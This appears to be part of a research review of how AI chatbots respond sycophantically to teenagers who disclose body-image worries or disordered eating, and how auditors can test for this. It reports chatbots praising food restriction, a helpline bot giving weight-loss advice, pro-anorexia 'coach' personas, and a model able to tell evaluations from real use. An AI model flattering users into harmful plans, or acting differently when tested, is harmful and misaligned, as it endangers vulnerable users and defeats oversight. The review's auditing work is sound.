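The best evidence on leading commercial models comes from mPACT, a benchmark that mpathic (2026) launched in May. Clinicians wrote multi-turn conversations and scored the models' replies. According to GeekWire, models generally avoided harmful responses, but eating disorders were their weakest area because users often present the warning signs as dieting, discipline or healthy living. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.2 was good at supporting users but the most likely to give harmful or risky information.

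In one conversation, a user casually mentioned a clear sign of disordered eating and the model praised it as a "smart mom move". The model agreed with the plan, probably because it failed to detect the danger, not because it recognised the illness and agreed to please the user. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that AI labs pay mpathic to help improve their models. mpathic therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such problems exist and can be fixed, though its scoring by clinicians is still stronger evidence than an automated grade.

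### What a safety score leaves out

The score in *Safer for Whom?* gives a reply two points for each category in which it is low-risk, one point for medium risk and none for high risk. Seven categories allow 14 points, and the score is the share of those points that the reply earns. The replies below are invented:

| Reply | Low-risk categories | Medium-risk categories | High-risk categories | Points | Safety score |
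|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1 | 12 of 14 | 86% |

Replies A and B get the same score, though only A contains something high-risk. Reply C might encourage a teenager to stop eating and still score better than B, which is merely bland. Averaging over thousands of replies obscures these differences further, so the share of replies with at least one high-risk rating is also worth checking.

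The score doesn't measure sycophancy either. Only one of its seven categories, negative self-beliefs, mentions sycophancy by name. The grading guide for that category fits the lunch disclosure quite well. It classes agreement with a distorted belief as high-risk and generic reassurance as medium-risk. A low-risk reply validates the emotion, doesn't endorse the belief and gently offers another way of seeing it. But the high-risk grade also covers replies that needn't involve agreement, such as rating a user's looks.

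A reply can also be unsafe without being sycophantic. If a teenager says she is happy with her body and the chatbot suggests a diet, it has contradicted her and may have harmed her. Agreement can be safe, as when she says skipping lunch leaves her exhausted and the chatbot says her exhaustion makes sense.

A single reply can't show whether a chatbot is being sycophantic, because sycophancy means the user's opinion changed the answer. A chatbot that tells a girl she is too big might be agreeing with her, or it might tell everyone the same thing.

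### A paired test

An auditor can separate these possibilities by sending the chatbot the same facts with opposite opinions. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she wears a larger size than her friends and that her doctor found her growth healthy last month. One version of the message ends "I am too big" and the other ends "I am fine". The auditor sends each version many times, always in a new conversation, and counts the replies that call her too big. Klem and Peters' test of moral sycophancy is similar, but uses the two sides of a dispute instead of two opinions.

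The following rates are invented:

| Chatbot | Calls her too big after "I am too big" | Calls her too big after "I am fine" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Third | 2% | 2% | 0 points |

The first chatbot's answers shift by 30 points depending on the user's opinion, which indicates sycophancy. It also calls her too big 10% of the time when she has said the opposite, so it has some bias against larger bodies. The second chatbot isn't sycophantic by this measure, but it is worse for the girl who feels fine. An auditor who sent only the first message would think these two chatbots were the same. Only the third does well on both counts.

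If the auditor sent each version 100 times, the margin of error on the 30-point shift would be about 11 points either way. More repetitions would shrink that margin but wouldn't show whether the shift holds for other teenagers, so the test also needs many different sets of facts.

The doctor's finding is important because, without it, a listener might reasonably treat "I am too big" as evidence about the girl's size, since she has seen her own body and the listener hasn't. The facts have to be clear enough that her opinion shouldn't change the answer.

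The facts in the test messages should sometimes contradict "I am fine." If the teenager also writes that she has stopped eating lunch and feels faint, the chatbot should challenge that claim. Agreeing would be sycophantic, but an auditor searching only for harsh replies would miss it. The auditor can test whether the chatbot agrees with her goal and plan in the same way, by having her say in one version that skipping lunch is a good idea and in the other that it is a bad one.

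Graders should judge only what a reply says about the teenager's claim, because the tone of a good reply will vary with the disclosure. A girl who says she is too big probably needs more sympathy than one who says she is fine. Graders also need a separate rule for replies that mix correction with affirmation. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes how models correct false statements while mixing in affirming phrases, and a teenager might remember only the affirming part.

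Tests should also vary the wording of the disclosure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a finding that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, so "Am I too big?" should be tested separately. *SyPS* (2026) warns that tests with one neutral prompt may understate the risk, since real users often express distress or a wish for validation. A disclosure that includes "please just be honest, everyone else lies to me" puts much more pressure on the chatbot than the same disclosure without it.

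### How audits can mislead

Many audits grade only a chatbot's first reply, which can't reveal co-rumination or reassurance seeking because both consist of repetition. Chatbots have behaved worse in longer tests. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots consistently missed warning signs of several conditions in young people, including eating disorders. According to the nonprofit's report, as quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, models often gave appropriate answers in brief exchanges, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones.

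Automated judges make large audits practical, but they can be too lenient. In *Safer for Whom?*, the judge rated risk lower than a clinician did in 18% of comparisons and higher in only 7%. Its ratings agreed most with the clinician's on negative self-beliefs, the category closest to belief agreement, and relatively poorly on concealment and stereotypes. The study used only one clinician, so it is hard to know how much of the difference reflects that person's own standards.

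Simple keyword rules can also misclassify replies. Pucci and colleagues used them to count refusals, and their results suggest that about 26 of Qwen's 45 replies to risky contexts in the clinician's sample should have been full refusals, but none were. Either those 45 replies were very unusual or the rules sometimes mistook advice for a refusal, in which case Qwen was less cautious than the table of refusals implies.

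Tests of chatbots often leave out the user's age. *Safer for Whom?* did not vary it, and Pucci and colleagues did not include it in their prompts. A chatbot might be more careful with someone who says she is 14, or her age might make no difference. Tests designed around children do specify age, but they tend to group eating disorders with other risks. KORA's *Risk taxonomy*, part of a child-safety benchmark, treats eating disorders and self-harm as a single risk. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that the average model failed in nearly half of KORA's scenarios, but these cover 25 kinds of risk, so the figure is weak evidence about body image. A newer youth benchmark from apgard has a separate category for disordered eating and body dissatisfaction, and its developers plan a version that tracks risk over time.

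Audits also go out of date quickly. The models that mPACT tested have successors, which may be better or worse, and a product can change while keeping its name. Winecoff and Klyman describe an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic until the company withdrew it. They also describe Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help. Tessa was supposed to give only prewritten answers, but its technology provider switched it to generative AI without the association's knowledge. In 2023 it began giving weight-loss advice, and the association shut it down.

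Newer models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though it has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. A carefully scripted disclosure from an invented teenager could be easier to identify as a test than a misspelled message sent at midnight.

The largest gap concerns companion chatbots, which can have a persona and remember past chats. Some users have created characters on them that promote anorexia. Audits of finished products are starting to appear. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) is based on more than 3,100 exchanges between researchers and five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. KORA has tested 11 conversational apps as a child would first find them, but with only four conversations for each risk. It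 groups eating disorders and self-harm as one risk, so an app's result for both comes from four conversations, all with a new user. A companion chatbot may respond quite differently to a teenager who has already criticised her body to it many times.

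## Which peer findings carry over to a chatbot

Research on friends can help predict how a chatbot's replies affect a teenager only if the same processes operate, which depends on what each process requires of the listener. For example, teenagers may compare their bodies with a thin friend's, which they can't do with a chatbot, but a chatbot can go over the same worry with them repeatedly, as a friend can.

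Many of the peer experiments used university students or older women rather than young teenagers, and all of them used human listeners. These two differences need separate evidence, because a study of adults using chatbots can't show what difference age makes, and a study of teenagers and their friends can't show whether a chatbot's agreement has the same effect as a friend's.

The verdicts below are for an ordinary text chatbot with no picture or invented life story. A peer process fails if it needs something the chatbot lacks, and weakens if the chatbot supplies only part of what it needs. It holds if the chatbot supplies what it needs about as well as a friend does, and may grow stronger if the chatbot supplies more than a friend would.

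| Peer process | What it requires of the listener | Does a chatbot supply it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the listener's body | A body to measure oneself against | No, unless the user imagines one | Fails |
| Competition over who is sickest | A rival who is also ill | No | Fails |
| Group norms | A place in a group that can accept or exclude the user | No, though it can describe what is normal | Weakens |
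| Reciprocal fat talk | Complaints about the listener's own body | Rarely, though the user can still criticise hers | Weakens |
| Approval from someone whose opinion counts | Standing in the user's eyes | Partly | Weakens |
| Self-verification | Feedback that the user considers accurate | Yes, if the user trusts it | Holds |
| Co-rumination | Willingness to stay on the subject | Yes, at any hour and for any length of time | May grow stronger |
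| Reassurance seeking | An answer every time the user asks | Yes, without losing patience | May grow stronger |

### From adults to teenagers

Adolescents' sensitivity to their peers' opinions may or may not extend to chatbots. A girl who cares intensely about what her classmates think might disregard what a chatbot says because it isn't a classmate, or she might come to see a friendly chatbot as a friend and care about what it says too. Much therefore depends on how far young people treat chatbots as someone who understands them.

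In an experiment with adolescents, *I am here for you* (2025) compared a relational chatbot style, closer to a companion's, with a transparent one that made clear it was AI. The same adolescents rated both. They felt emotionally closer to the relational style (3.62 against 2.83), saw it as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and trusted it slightly more (3.95 against 3.64). Style accounted for about 25% of the otherwise unexplained variation in closeness, but only 2% of that in trust. The adolescents did not find the relational style significantly more helpful, so a company can apparently make teenagers feel closer to a chatbot without making its help seem better. Feeling closer to a chatbot does not necessarily mean accepting its opinion of your body.

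There is some evidence that children give in to machines more easily than adults do. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, used a classic conformity test, in which people match lines by length after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults took the test alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid robots. The adults often went along with the people but resisted the robots. The study also tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*, and they did conform to the robots.

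Teenagers fall between those two groups, and a 13-year-old could resemble either. Unlike a chatbot, the robots also had the advantage of being in the room and outnumbering the child. But a teenager who asks a chatbot about her appearance has no clear right answer to compare with its reply, as the children did when they judged the lines.

Most other comparisons of human and machine listeners involve adults. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or a machine that performed equally well. The average age was about 29, and the youngest sample averaged 18.6. The evidence below on the second gap is therefore mostly about adults, and applying it to younger teenagers is a guess.

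### Bodies and rivals

In the experiments on fat talk, a thin speaker seemed to do damage partly because listeners compared their bodies with the speaker's. A chatbot has no body, so it can't do damage this way. In *Private Yet Social* (2024), 26 women with eating disorders, aged 18 to 38, used a support chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days. One valued its focus on her because it kept her from comparing herself with people in online communities.

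When the researchers asked another participant how she pictured the chatbot, she described "a teacher who is originally thin, healthy, and has control over their eating", although nothing in its design suggested this. She was one of 26 participants and didn't report feeling worse for it, but someone preoccupied with thinness may well picture an unseen listener as thin.

Competition over who is sickest also requires another person who is ill, and a chatbot can't be ill. But Winecoff and Klyman note that people with anorexia often compete with themselves. A teenager can try to beat her own record from last week, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations could help her keep track. Competing with herself would still be harmful, but we couldn't learn much about it from research on rivalry between patients.

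Face-rating tools reintroduce comparison of appearance, even though no peer is involved. Behounek (2026), in *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?*, interviewed Emily Hemendinger, who treats eating disorders and body image problems at the University of Colorado. Hemendinger described "looksmaxxing", a trend that encourages teenagers, particularly boys, to optimise their appearance, sometimes by dangerous means. She said people now upload a photo to an AI tool and ask it to "rate me really harshly".

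A score out of ten is a comparison with other faces that the user never sees. Festinger thought people prefer to judge themselves by an objective standard. Appearance has no such standard, but a score may look like one. A boy can dismiss a classmate who calls him ugly as cruel, but he may find it harder to dismiss a number from software.

A chatbot that gives a boy a low score because he asked it to be harsh is going along with his wishes while insulting him. An auditor who looked only for flattery would miss this kind of sycophancy. The evidence so far is a clinician's account, which doesn't show how many teenagers use these tools or how they feel a week later.

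### Shared experience and invented pasts

A friend who hears "I'm so fat" can answer "ugh, me too", but chatbots seldom do. Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, gave 24,114 posts from Reddit's mental health communities to three language models and compared their replies with those of community members. Replies from GPT-4-Turbo, the main model in the comparison, used words such as "I" and "my" 70% less often than the human replies. They contained more emotional support but almost no personal stories. The models are now old, and newer ones may sound more personal, but an ordinary chatbot still has no body of its own to complain about.

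Findings on reciprocal fat talk still partly apply to chatbots, because in the experiment by Cruwys and colleagues, the harm seemed to depend on how much each woman joined in. If people talk themselves into disliking their bodies, a listener who asks "what bothers you most about how you look?" could cause some of the same harm as one who complains about herself. The findings apply less strongly to chatbots, though, because the woman in that experiment had a friend to keep up with, while a chatbot user is under no pressure to match anyone.

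A persona can give a chatbot the personal history it lacks. For *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built RecoveryTeller, a chatbot that presented itself as someone who had recovered from an eating disorder. It usually told a short story about its own struggles, then offered support based on it. In a check on 73 Reddit posts, RecoveryTeller shared experiences of its own in 68 replies, while WellnessBot, the comparison chatbot, did so in at most one. The two gave similar amounts of emotional support and advice, so the invented past was the main difference between them.

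Twenty-six women with eating disorders, aged 18 to 39, then used each chatbot for ten days, in random order. Although the researchers had told them that RecoveryTeller's experiences were simulated, 18 women felt a stronger bond with RecoveryTeller and two with WellnessBot. For emotional support, 16 favored RecoveryTeller and eight favored WellnessBot. One participant said that WellnessBot's empathy tended to stop at "I understand", while RecoveryTeller also said it had been through something similar.

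The bond did not make RecoveryTeller more convincing to everyone. Fourteen women trusted the two chatbots equally. Overall, 13 preferred WellnessBot and nine preferred RecoveryTeller. One woman said she trusted RecoveryTeller less because it insisted that it had had exactly the same experiences as her. Choi, Yoo and colleagues distinguish emotional trust, which is feeling understood, from epistemic trust, which is accepting what the chatbot says as reliable. Emotional trust led to epistemic trust for only some participants.

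The chatbot's invented past and its claim to a better life also brought back upward comparison, even though it had no body. One woman said that hearing from someone who had already recovered gave her a sense of "distance and even deprivation".

A persona can claim more shared experience than any friend, because it can adapt its past to the user. RecoveryTeller told a woman with anorexia that it used to skip meals, and told a woman with binge eating disorder that its hardest moments had been binges. A friend has only one history, and much of it won't match the user's. Matching every time might make a persona's "me too" more comforting, or less believable if users notice that its past changes to fit them.

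RecoveryTeller's instructions ruled out weight-loss advice, triggering details and comparisons with other people's bodies. Winecoff and Klyman cite 2024 reports that characters on Character.AI, a platform where users can create chatbots with personalities, instead encouraged disordered eating, for instance by acting as a "coach". A character like this could offer much of what a pro-eating-disorder community does, such as company, a shared goal and someone who claims to be closer to reaching it. It could do so in private, with no other members who might object.

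The reports are good evidence that such characters existed, but they don't establish how many teenagers talked to them or whether anyone became more ill as a result. The RecoveryTeller study makes harm more plausible, since it found that people can bond with a past they know is invented. But those participants wanted support with recovery, and a teenager who seeks out a pro-anorexia character may already have decided what she wants to hear.

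### How much a chatbot's approval is worth

Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, argues that empathy persuades people partly because it takes effort, such as the hour a friend spends listening to someone's troubles, and that AI replies are therefore less credible as "costly signals". *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that human empathy also leads people to expect closeness and commitment later on, and that this expectation weakens when empathy is automated or takes little effort. For example, a friend who approves of your diet might sit with you at lunch tomorrow, which a chatbot can't do.

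The best support for this argument comes from experiments that change only whether a reply is labelled as human or AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who received AI-written responses to their own emotional situations. Participants who believed a person had written the response found it more empathic and supportive than did those who believed it came from AI, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The difference came mainly from responses that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, as chatbots typically do when they comfort a teenager.

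Other experiments have found a smaller penalty. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate relationship advice from 1 to 5. Half the texts came from GPT-4 and half from people, and the researchers varied the label independently of the real author. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 participants and a more prominent label, advice labelled as AI scored lower on overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41).

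The averages from the first experiment are useful because they allow a comparison between honestly labelled texts:

| Rating | Human advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Recognises the person's feelings | 3.58 | 3.98 |
| Wants to engage with empathy | 3.96 | 4.13 |
| Seems to have had similar emotions or experiences | 3.46 | 3.23 |

The AI advice scored higher on everything except shared experience. This suggests that readers mark a chatbot down for having no past, but that good wording more than makes up for it in their overall opinion. However, the study used texts that earlier readers had thought most human, and GPT-4 had been told to sound human, so ordinary chatbot replies might score lower.

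The two sets of experiments probably had different results because of who was judging. Festor and colleagues' participants read advice meant for someone else, while Rubin and colleagues' participants read replies about their own troubles. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also used outside judges, who rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which were which. People who don't need comfort may judge a reply mainly by how well it is written.

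People's choices suggest that they still prefer to receive empathy from a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose a human or an AI reply, with truthful labels. They usually chose the human reply, but rated the AI replies more highly when they chose those. Two of the samples were undergraduates with an average age of about 19, the closest this research comes to teenagers. The ratings may overstate how good the AI replies were, because people who like chatbots would have chosen them more often. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, describes the same pattern in the wider literature.

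These experiments compare chatbots with strangers, such as research assistants and crisis responders, and none tested a chatbot against a friend. A best friend has far more standing with a teenager than a kind stranger does, which is the main reason to think approval has less effect when it comes from a chatbot. It still has some effect, since people clearly respond to a chatbot's warmth. But the experiments measured how replies made people feel, not whether praise for a plan made anyone more likely to carry it out.

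Group norms have less force with a chatbot for a similar reason. A girl who refuses to join in with fat talk risks losing some of her friends' goodwill, a risk she doesn't face when she disagrees with a chatbot. Its replies can still give her an idea of what is normal. Aaron Flores, a dietitian whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, expects AI to reflect a world "full of diet culture".

Some users treat a single chatbot as the voice of a group. Several women in the RecoveryTeller study thought the chatbot's stories came from many people who had recovered, and another asked it what "normal people" focus on instead of food and weight. A chatbot can't exclude a teenager as a group can, but it might have some of a group's influence if she takes its opinion as everyone's.

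### Apparent neutrality

Teenagers may find a chatbot's approval less affectionate than a friend's but more informative. When a girl says she is fat and a friend replies "you're not fat", she can put the reply down to politeness. A chatbot has no friendship to protect, so she may take its answer as an outsider's honest view, even though it may mostly reflect what she said first.

The participants in *Private Yet Social* trusted WellnessBot a great deal. None of them questioned its credibility, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong, and none reported any harm from it. In the chat logs, however, the chatbot praised a woman with anorexia for limiting what she ate and congratulated another participant on losing weight. Many participants thought AI was reliable because it draws on data, and one assumed the data included the experiences of people who had recovered.

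Eating disorders may make such trust riskier. Cheri Levinson, a psychologist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that people with these illnesses often think in black and white, which makes it hard for them to question advice that sounds authoritative. Another interviewee said that people with anorexia may treat general information about diet or exercise as rules.

Self-verification carries over to chatbots because it depends on feedback that the person considers accurate. A girl who already believes she is too big has good reason to accept a chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

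It is harder to argue that self-verification grows stronger with a chatbot. In the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, people trusted machines about as much as they trusted other people but saw them as less competent, even when both performed equally well. Many of those machines were much cruder than current chatbots. People also want confirmation partly because it helps them predict how others will treat them, and a chatbot's opinion does not help a teenager predict how anyone at school will treat her.

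### Privacy and limitless patience

Friends often limit these conversations without meaning to, because they get bored, change the subject or need to go to bed. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports researchers' concern that frictionless support that always agrees could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships. In co-rumination, friction may be what eventually ends the conversation.

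WellnessBot had none of these limits, and participants liked that. One compared it to a friend who was "always there for me 24/7". But it sometimes brought the conversation back to eating after the user had changed the subject. When one participant described a quarrel with her mother about a charitable donation, it expressed sympathy and then asked whether she had had any symptoms that day. Its designers had built it to look for warning signs, so the question made sense, but a chatbot that remembers a teenager's worries about her body could also keep bringing them up.

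A chatbot's responses may also come to reflect a user's mood. Winecoff and Klyman cite a study in which ChatGPT's responses scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after it processed traumatic stories. Richard Lopez, whom they interviewed, was worried enough about co-rumination to suggest that an AI tool should stop working when a young person is venting very negatively.

The usage figures give this worry little support so far. Over the ten days of *Private Yet Social*, none of the 26 women talked to the chatbot significantly more as time went on. Five talked to it less, and the other 21 showed no clear trend. The typical day involved three exchanges, although one woman had 104 in a single day. Ten days is a short time, however, and a chatbot designed for recovery may be less absorbing than a companion chatbot.

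Co-rumination might be weaker with a chatbot in one way, because friends take turns talking about their problems and a chatbot has none to add. The teenager would hear less about other people's problems, but she would also spend the whole conversation on her own.

Friends discourage repeated reassurance seeking more clearly than chatbots do. A girl who asks "do I look fat?" every evening will eventually notice that her friend is tired of the question. A chatbot can answer as kindly the twentieth time as the first. Its wording may also vary, and a slightly less emphatic "no" gives an anxious person something new to doubt. But she won't lose a friend by asking a chatbot, and losing friends is part of the harm that reassurance seeking does.

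Privacy makes it easier to start a conversation about body image or eating. One woman in *Private Yet Social* said that she had to be mindful of a counsellor's feelings, but not of a chatbot's. This could help someone who has never told anyone about the problem. This benefit may be limited to subjects people feel ashamed of, because Zhou and colleagues found that people generally disclose about as much to other people as to machines. Winecoff and Klyman point out that the same privacy could make a teenager more willing to ask how to hide her symptoms.

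A friend who hears "I'm going to start skipping lunch" can look alarmed, which shows the teenager that the plan is not normal. The friend can also watch whether she eats in the canteen and tell a teacher. A chatbot sees only what the user types. It can urge the teenager to talk to someone, but she has to decide to do it. This sometimes works. When WellnessBot suggested that a woman with anorexia speak to her husband, she chose to tell him, and he then looked into hospital treatment. But a teenager can ignore the suggestion, and unless the company has built in some way of alerting an adult, nobody who knows her will find out from the chatbot.

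### What would overturn the verdicts

None of the verdicts is based on a study of teenagers who confided in a chatbot about their bodies. A study of adults could show that a verdict is wrong about how a chatbot differs from a peer as a listener, but testing whether the verdict applies to 14-year-olds would require a study of teenagers. The findings in the last column would have to come from studies of text chatbots without a persona, because a persona can bring back comparison, rivalry and fat talk.

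| Verdict | What it rests on | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the listener's body fails | Mostly inference, with interviews from one small study | Users often picture the chatbot's body, and feel worse the thinner they imagine it |
| Competition over who is sickest fails | Inference alone | Users restrict their eating to outdo the chatbot, or other users it describes |
| Group norms weaken | Inference from an experiment with robots, adults and young children | Teenagers accept a chatbot's idea of a normal body as readily as their classmates' |
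| Reciprocal fat talk weakens | Evidence that chatbots rarely share experiences; the effect on users is inference | Users criticise their bodies as much with a chatbot as with a friend who joins in |
| Approval weakens | Experiments on how adults rate empathy | A chatbot's praise for a plan changes behaviour as much as a friend's praise |
| Self-verification holds | Inference, supported by adults' trust in one chatbot | Users who dislike their bodies dismiss a chatbot's agreement as automatic |
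| Co-rumination may grow stronger | Inference alone; ten days of usage figures don't support it | Users tire of the subject as quickly as friends do, or feel no worse after long conversations |
| Reassurance seeking may grow stronger | Inference alone | Users ask a chatbot no more often than they would ask a friend, and doubt its answers no more |

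## What is known about effects on teenagers and other users

A chatbot's agreement can affect a teenager's eating only if she tells it how she feels about her body, and nobody knows how many teenagers do. Survey estimates of related behaviour, such as asking a chatbot for emotional support, range from about one in eight teenagers to nearly three in four.

### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

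*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025) gives the highest estimate. It counts anyone aged 13 to 17 who had ever used a companion chatbot, and many of them may have tried one for fun without confiding in it. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, gives the lowest estimate. It asked specifically about emotional support or advice.

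Three other surveys fall in between. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Thorn, a nonprofit that works on children's safety online, asked about guidance on sensitive or intimate topics, according to Vilcarino's *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the most recent of the five, asked about discussing feelings or personal problems.

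| Survey | Who took part | When | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 people aged 13–17 | Spring 2025 | Used a companion chatbot | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 people aged 13–17 | Autumn 2025 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
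| Thorn, reported by Vilcarino | More than 1,000 people aged 9–17 | 2025 | Sought a chatbot's guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic | 29% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 people aged 9–17 | March 2026 | Used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 32% |

The last figure is 37% of those who used AI, or about 32% of everyone in the survey.

Much of the variation between surveys probably comes from how they worded their questions. A girl who asks ChatGPT what to do about a falling-out has discussed a personal problem, but she might not call that emotional support. Common Sense Media also asked in 2026 about AI of any kind, including the summaries that appear above search results. The younger children in its survey discussed their feelings with AI less often than the older teenagers did, so age doesn't explain why its figure is so much higher than Pew's.

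Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one in five adolescents use chatbots for emotional support. The estimate comes from a survey by McBain and colleagues, but about 40% of the population it represents is aged 18 to 21, and 24% of that group had asked for such advice. This implies a rate of about 16% among those under 18. Use also seems to be growing, as the rate for the whole age range was 13% in a similar survey a year earlier, which used slightly different wording.

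Chat records give a much lower figure, partly because they count conversations rather than people. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while 4.9% touched on mental health. The abstract describes this as a study of adolescents, but the methods include no step for identifying users' ages. The conversations also came from a public collection, which people with painful things to disclose might well avoid.

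### Whether any survey counts body-image disclosures

None of these surveys seems to report how many teenagers tell a chatbot that they dislike their bodies. The closest figure comes from Common Sense Media, which found that 57% of young people who used AI had sought information or advice about their health or body. The share was 42% among users aged 9 to 12 and 75% among those aged 16 and 17. Most did this only occasionally, and 18% did so at least once a week.

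The 57% includes teenagers who ask about a sprained ankle or read a search summary about acne, so the share who disclose body dissatisfaction could be far smaller. It could also be larger than 57%, because a girl who tells a chatbot that she hates how she looks might think of that as discussing her feelings and answer "never" to the question about health.

The same survey asked young people where they would turn first. For questions about their health or body, 12% chose a chatbot and 73% a trusted adult. Among those who used AI every day, 27% chose a chatbot. Across the whole sample, 5% would go to a chatbot first about their feelings or personal problems. Young people may expect a chatbot to know facts about bodies even if they wouldn't choose it for comfort. That would matter for a question like "am I too big?", which sounds factual but is often a request for comfort.

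Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* describes a Google-sponsored survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in those countries. The questionnaire, in the lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), includes questions on how often a chatbot responds in affirming ways, whether the teenager has acted on its advice and whether a doctor has diagnosed an eating disorder, but none on body image. Researchers could use the answers to check whether teenagers with a diagnosis receive more affirming replies, but not to tell whether the chatbot was affirming a feeling, a belief or a diet.

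In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, 28% had told a friend and 16% had told a trusted adult. If they are equally private about body-image disclosures, parents and doctors will hear about only a minority of these conversations, whether they went well or badly.

About 92% of those users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice. These ratings are also weak evidence of benefit because, as with co-rumination, someone can value a conversation that makes her worse.

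### What young people write on Reddit

Surveys count users but provide little detail about their conversations. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied posts about companion chatbots from 260 Reddit communities. They started with 895,600 posts, filtered them by keyword, and then used a language model to identify those probably written by people aged 13 to 17. Their final analysis used 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

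About 40% of those posts fell under the theme of chatbots as an emotional outlet that is always available. Some users found it easier to say difficult things when no real person could judge them. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt able to tell a crush about their feelings. Others became so attached that they gave up sleep, schoolwork or contact with friends. One user knew the chatbot was artificial but still felt guilty towards it about pursuing someone at school.

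None of the seven broad themes that Namvarpour and colleagues identified concerns body image. This doesn't mean that teenagers rarely discuss their bodies with companion chatbots, because the researchers were studying overreliance and their search favoured posts about attachment, distress and attempts to cut down. A girl who had one harmful conversation about her weight but never became attached to the chatbot would probably not appear in the data.

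The ages are also guesses, since nobody could verify a writer's age. When the researchers tested the language model on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage matched other judgements of the text, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. People who post about chatbots on Reddit may also have stronger feelings about them, good or bad, than most teenagers do.

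The study mainly shows that some young people form relationships with chatbots in which the chatbot's approval could matter to them. It doesn't measure how often this happens, or whether a chatbot's opinion of someone's body changes what they eat.

### Experiments on agreement

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned teenagers to a chatbot that agrees with their harsh remarks about their bodies or to one that doesn't, and then measured their eating. Nagata and colleagues cite none in their September 2026 review. The best experimental evidence on chatbot agreement comes from adults who were having arguments with other people.

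In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues describe three experiments with about 2,400 participants. Some imagined themselves in a dispute, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sycophantic replies, which took their side, or replies that did not. According to Nagata and colleagues' summary, a single sycophantic interaction made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility.

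Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again, so people could return to the chatbot that is worse for them. When the researchers made the tone of the replies more neutral but kept the content, the effects were much the same. This fits the idea that what a reply endorses matters more than its warmth.

These are the strongest results available on whether agreement changes what people believe. They make it plausible that a chatbot could strengthen a teenager's belief that she needs to lose weight. But someone in a quarrel usually wants to hear that they were right, so agreement is pleasant, whereas a girl who says she is disgusting may be hoping that the chatbot will disagree. If it agrees, she might believe it, as self-verification theory predicts, or she might be hurt and stop using the chatbot.

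Agreeing with a teenager's plan to skip lunch is closer to what Cheng and colleagues tested, because she may be pleased to hear that it's a good idea. But their experiments measured what adults believed and intended straight after a conversation about a conflict, such as whether they would apologise to a friend, which is a very different decision from whether to eat. The experiments also didn't follow participants to see whether the conflict got worse.

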